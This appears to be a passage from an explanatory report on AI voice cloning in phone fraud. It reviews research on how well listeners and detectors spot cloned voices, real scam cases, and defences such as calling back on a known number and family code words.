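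Detectors do worse on new material. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) reports that detection collapsed when researchers added speech from eight recent text-to-speech systems absent from training. In *TwinShift*, Hong, Chung and colleagues (2025) paired each of six synthesis systems with its own set of speakers and found that detectors performed poorly when both the system and the speakers were new. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), the AUROC of leading audio detectors fell by about half on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that had circulated in the real world. A drop of that size would take a detector from an AUROC near 100% to about 50%, which is chance level.

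### Phone-quality audio

Phone lines cut off high frequencies and compress the rest, which removes much of what detectors use. *SONAR* (2025) reports that one detector's equal error rate rose from about 6% to nearly 50% as researchers reduced the audio from 16,000 to 4,000 samples per second. Ordinary phone audio has 8,000. Some cues survive. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026), a detector that used only statistics of the lowest resonance of the vocal tract had nearly the same error rate in all seven transmission conditions, but it was not accurate enough to use alone.

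Training on real calls helps more. For *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft sent synthetic speech through actual phone calls, either feeding it directly into the phone or playing it through a nearby loudspeaker. They trained detectors on these recordings as well as on standard collections. For the test, 80 people played customers and fraudsters in calls to a staged call centre, using cloning tools of their choice. With the cut-off set so that 1% of genuine callers triggered an alarm, the selected detector caught 88.2% of the fakes fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. Versions trained only on the standard collections did much worse. A small detector with realistic training also beat detectors about 90 times its size that lacked it.

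Limiting false alarms to 1% is a stricter test than the equal error rate suggests. On ASVspoof 5, the same detector had an equal error rate of only 3.8% but missed 34% of the fakes when Delgado and colleagues allowed 1% false alarms. By the bell-curve model, a listener with the d' of 0.92 from the 2026 game who wrongly rejected only 1% of real speakers would miss about 92% of fakes.

That comparison draws on two very different sets of clips, and none of these studies asked people to judge the Microsoft calls. The callers also used only ten speech engines, some of which may have produced clips used to train the detector. The result shows that a detector can work well over a phone line, but not that it would recognise a cloning system released after its training.

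## Clones taken for the real speaker, and what follows for phone fraud

A fraudster who phones a mother using a clone of her daughter's voice needs her to believe she is hearing her daughter. Her ability to tell that a machine made the voice matters only if she considers that possibility, and she has little reason to if she believes she has recognised her child. Fraudsters who impersonate relatives therefore find the mistake measured by the identity task more useful than the one measured by the real-or-fake task. By contrast, a caller who poses as an unknown bank clerk has no particular voice to match.

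### How often a clone passes for its speaker

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid ran both tasks on the same voices. They used recordings of 220 US residents answering 32 prompts, some by reading a script and some in their own words. They gave each speaker's first two recordings to ElevenLabs' instant cloning service and had the clone speak the words of all the recordings. The clips averaged about five seconds.

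For the identity task, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be AI-generated.

| Pair of clips | "Same person" answers, median listener |
|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83% |
| Real recordings of two similar speakers | 11% |
| A real recording and a clone of a different speaker | 4% |

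Each listener judged 40 pairs of six kinds, so 83% means listeners accepted roughly five out of six clones on average. The clones were imperfect, since only 27% of listeners accepted every clone, while 59% accepted every real pair from one speaker. The 11% for different speakers shows that listeners didn't answer "same" to everything. It is weaker evidence of how well they tell similar voices apart, because the researchers picked the pairs with TitaNet, a speaker-recognition model whose similarity scores match human judgments only roughly.

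*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a much larger test, gave a lower figure. It collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures, with clones from another commercial system, Cartesia's Sonic 3. Listeners answered "same" for 59% of the pairs that combined a real recording with a clone. When both recordings were real and from one speaker, they answered "same" for only 69% of pairs taken from different interviews or podcasts, compared with 91% of pairs taken from the same recording.

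Much of the gap between the two studies may therefore come from the real recordings rather than the clones. A public figure sounds different from one studio to the next, whereas the 220 speakers recorded themselves through a single web application, probably with the same microphone throughout. Replacing a real recording with a clone lowered "same" answers by 10 percentage points in Tang and Groh's study and by 17 in the earlier one, which is too little to reliably protect listeners from phone fraud. The two drops are only roughly comparable because the first is a difference between averages and the second a difference between medians.

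Some clones are also much more convincing than others, which an average doesn't show. In Tang and Groh's data, a majority of listeners accepted the clone in 58% of the 400 pairs and rejected it in 26%, and the rest were ties. Some clones convinced every listener, while others convinced none. Part of that variation is chance, since only about ten people judged each pair. The rest matters for fraud because a fraudster can generate several versions of a sentence and use the best one.

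In the real-or-fake task, another 300 listeners heard single clips from the same collection, after hearing two labelled examples of each kind. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which gives a d' of about 0.72. One listener in five did no better than chance on the clones. A fraudster needs the listener to take the clone for the right person and also fail to notice that it is synthetic. Because different people did the two tasks, the results don't show how often both would happen with the same listener.

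### Voices the listener knows

The main limit of these results is that the listeners mostly did not know the speakers. Barrington, Cooper and Farid used recordings of strangers. Tang and Groh used public figures, but 78% of judgments came from people who did not pick the speaker's name from a list of four.

Knowing a voice could make a clone easier or harder to detect. A parent can compare a call with years of memories. But research that Tang and Groh cite shows that people often mistake two recordings of a stranger for two different people, and do so less when they know the speaker. Someone who has heard a daughter with a cold, in tears and on bad lines has learned to accept a wide range of sounds as her, and a slightly wrong clone may fall within that range. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher whom Arshad (2026) interviewed for *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake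 a kidnapping*, says that people become less guarded when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know.

The experiments with known voices are small and don't settle whether knowing a speaker helps people detect a clone. Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, cloned a professor's voice with Tacotron 2 and about three hours of recordings. They asked 102 people to judge ten real clips and eleven fakes. Fourteen students who knew him in person identified 63% of the fakes, and 19 who knew him only from online lectures identified 55%. But 17 of his colleagues identified 27%, the same as the remaining 52 participants, most of whom did not know his voice.

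Familiarity alone can't explain that pattern. The students were also younger than the colleagues and worked in IT. Barnekow et al. suspect that some participants ignored the request to listen only once. The scoring left out "no idea" answers and gave half weight to "rather fake" and "rather real", so the percentages can't be compared with those from other tests. Tacotron 2 is also far behind the systems that fraudsters can use now.

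López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, used ElevenLabs clones of ten Spanish celebrities, each made from one to two minutes of speech. Their 28 Spanish listeners classified 76.7% of clips correctly when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. An earlier survey of 200 people, cited in the paper, found a large benefit, with accuracy of about 80% for familiar voices and 50% for unfamiliar ones.

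Recognising a television presenter's voice is also a weak substitute for knowing a sister's. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), people who knew the speaker behind an animated character's cloned voice often remarked on its likeness to the real voice, but also on differences. However, they were judging the character's personality, not whether a call was genuine. In August, the University of York announced a study in which members of the public will compare Sir Michael Caine's real recordings with his licensed ElevenLabs replica (*Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research*, 2026).

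None of these studies played people a clone of a close relative over a phone line. A call would probably give the listener less information about the voice than a studio recording. According to *A model for person perception from familiar and unfamiliar voices*, people identify famous voices better from longer recordings, and filtering the sound generally makes familiar voices harder to recognise. A phone line filters the sound, and a staged emergency may include only a few seconds of the supposed relative's voice.

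### Most suspicious voices would be real

If clones are rare, most of the calls that listeners flag as clones will be real, even if the listeners do better than chance. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 calls use a clone, and that people judge them as accurately as Barrington, Cooper and Farid's listeners judged clips. They would flag 61 of the clones and 32.6% of the 9,900 real calls, or about 3,227 real calls. Fewer than 2% of the flagged calls would be clones.

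People couldn't practically use a phone if they doubted every third caller, so the second row of the table assumes that they tell clones from real voices equally well but flag only 1% of real calls. The hit rate in that row is calculated from the same d' of 0.72. The third row uses results from the phone-trained detector that Delgado and colleagues tested at Microsoft, for fakes fed directly into the phone.

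| | Clones flagged, of 100 | Real calls flagged, of 9,900 | Clones among flagged calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners as in the 2025 test | 61 | 3,227 | 1.9% |
| Same hearing, 1% false alarms | 5 | 99 | 5% |
| Phone-trained detector, 1% false alarms | 88 | 99 | 47% |

The share of clones in this example is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. Clones might be far more common among calls in which a relative urgently asks for money. If they made up half of such calls, 65% of the voices that listeners flagged would be clones, as would 37% of the voices they accepted. A suspicion would then be worth acting on, but a voice that sounds right would still be poor evidence that the caller is genuine.

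Making listeners more suspicious would not solve the problem, because they would also turn away more real callers. Players in Müller and Choong's study already rejected more than a third of genuine clips. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, brief training did not clearly improve people's ability to tell real voices from fake ones.

### From a wrong answer to a payment

A listener who accepts 39% of clones as real in a test would not necessarily lose money to 39% of cloned callers. The test has no story, no request and no consequences, and listeners know that some voices are fake. Two studies from 2026 made the task somewhat more realistic.

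Gohsen and colleagues tested whether people detect fake speech less accurately when their attention is divided. Participants first heard a real sample of each newsreader. They then judged whether speech was real or fake, either while only listening or while also watching a stream of digits and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Their accuracy was 68% when they only listened and 66% when they also did the digit task. But only 11 of the 30 participants found listening alone easier, so the digit task can't have been very demanding. The number of fakes caught also varied more between participants during the digit task, so distraction may have made some of them less accurate.

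Accuracy reached 75% with news footage, though each person judged only eight videos. Practice could account for some of the gain, because the footage always came last, after 48 audio clips. However, Gohsen and colleagues found no significant improvement between the first and second halves of the audio test.

Bhatti and colleagues used realistic content, the openings of bank, tax and prize scams. Their 22 listeners judged 16 clips with 37.5% accuracy, but this figure exaggerates how far below chance they performed, because they could also answer "unsure" and the researchers counted that as wrong. The clip-by-clip figures imply that between 11% and 21% of answers were "unsure" and that 42% to 47% of the remaining answers were right. That puts d' much closer to zero than the −0.6 or lower that would follow if everyone had chosen "human" or "AI". The AI voices were stock voices that copied nobody,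 so the study did not test whether people would recognise a clone of someone they know.

A detection score can overstate or understate how many people a fraudster would succeed with. Some listeners commented that they labelled a clip as AI because they expected a bank to use automated calls, so they did not take a synthetic voice as a sign of fraud. Noticing something wrong may not protect people either, since Bhatti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people often complied with scam calls despite voicing suspicion. Other people would refuse to send money to any caller, however convincing the voice.

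Confirmed clones are hard to find even among well-known cases. The fake Biden robocall of January 2024 is confirmed because investigators identified the people behind it, but it was meant to keep voters away from a primary rather than to take their money. According to Barrington, Cooper and Farid, a political consultant had the audio made with ElevenLabs for $150 and was later fined $6 million.

Arshad describes a phone fraud in which a clone is likely but unproven. One morning in May, a man rang Deborah Del Mastro in Martinez, California, and said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. She then heard what she took for her daughter's voice, crying and apologising, before it cut off. The man kept her on the phone for five hours while she wired $5,400 to Mexico, but her daughter had been at work the whole time.

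The main evidence that the caller used a voice clone is Del Mastro's certainty that she heard her daughter. A few seconds of another frightened woman's voice might also have convinced her, since fraudsters impersonated people by phone long before voice cloning. But cloning would have been easy. Arshad reports that when Consumer Reports examined six cloning products in March 2025, four required users only to tick a box confirming that they had the right to copy a voice.

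Estimates of total losses have the same weakness. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad also cites, estimates that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. This is not an official count of reported losses. About 12% of the scams that respondents reported involved "AI or a deepfake", a category much broader than cloned voices. Victims may also fail to notice a clone, or blame AI for what a human impostor did. The 12% is a share of incidents, not of money, so multiplying it by $68 billion would not give the amount lost to AI scams.

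### Checks that don't depend on the voice

Ending the call and ringing the relative on a known number avoids having to judge whether the voice is real. This exposed the fraud in Martinez, but only after Del Mastro had paid. The caller had given her a stream of orders, asked whether anyone was with her and told her not to speak, all of which made it harder to check. A second phone, or another person who can make the call, makes checking easier under that pressure. If the relative doesn't answer, the family still doesn't know whether the emergency is real.

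A family code word works even when the relative can't be reached elsewhere. Hyun recommends agreeing on one in advance. A stranger must not be able to find it online, and the person who takes the call has to remember to ask for it while frightened. A demand for money is a better reason to use either check than an odd-sounding voice, because many clones don't sound odd and many real callers do. Checking a genuine call usually causes only a few minutes' delay.

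Barrington, Cooper and Farid tentatively suggest asking open questions to keep the caller talking, a third defence and one that does rely on hearing. Listeners in their real-or-fake task had done better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a follow-up, they played 25 new clips to 30 people. Median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips that combined the two. However, the unscripted clips still tended to be longer, and neither length nor script had a statistically significant effect when the researchers analysed them together.

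López-Jareño and colleagues offer some independent support. Their listeners caught 71% of clones speaking words from Spanish interviews, compared with 51% of clones reading from Spanish audiobooks. They did no better with interviews than with audiobooks in Japanese, which almost none of them understood. The interviews and audiobooks came from different speakers, so speaking style may not fully explain the difference in Spanish.

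More importantly, neither study tested whether clones could answer questions. The clones only repeated words that the real speakers had already said. On a live call, a fraudster could reply in person using voice conversion, which can preserve the timing of natural speech, or have a language model handle the conversation. Longer speech might also help people accept genuine callers more than it helps them catch clones. In the main real-or-fake task, listeners unanimously classified six recordings correctly. All six were real, and five were unscripted. An open question may therefore be more useful if it asks for something only the real relative would know, which makes it work much like a code word.
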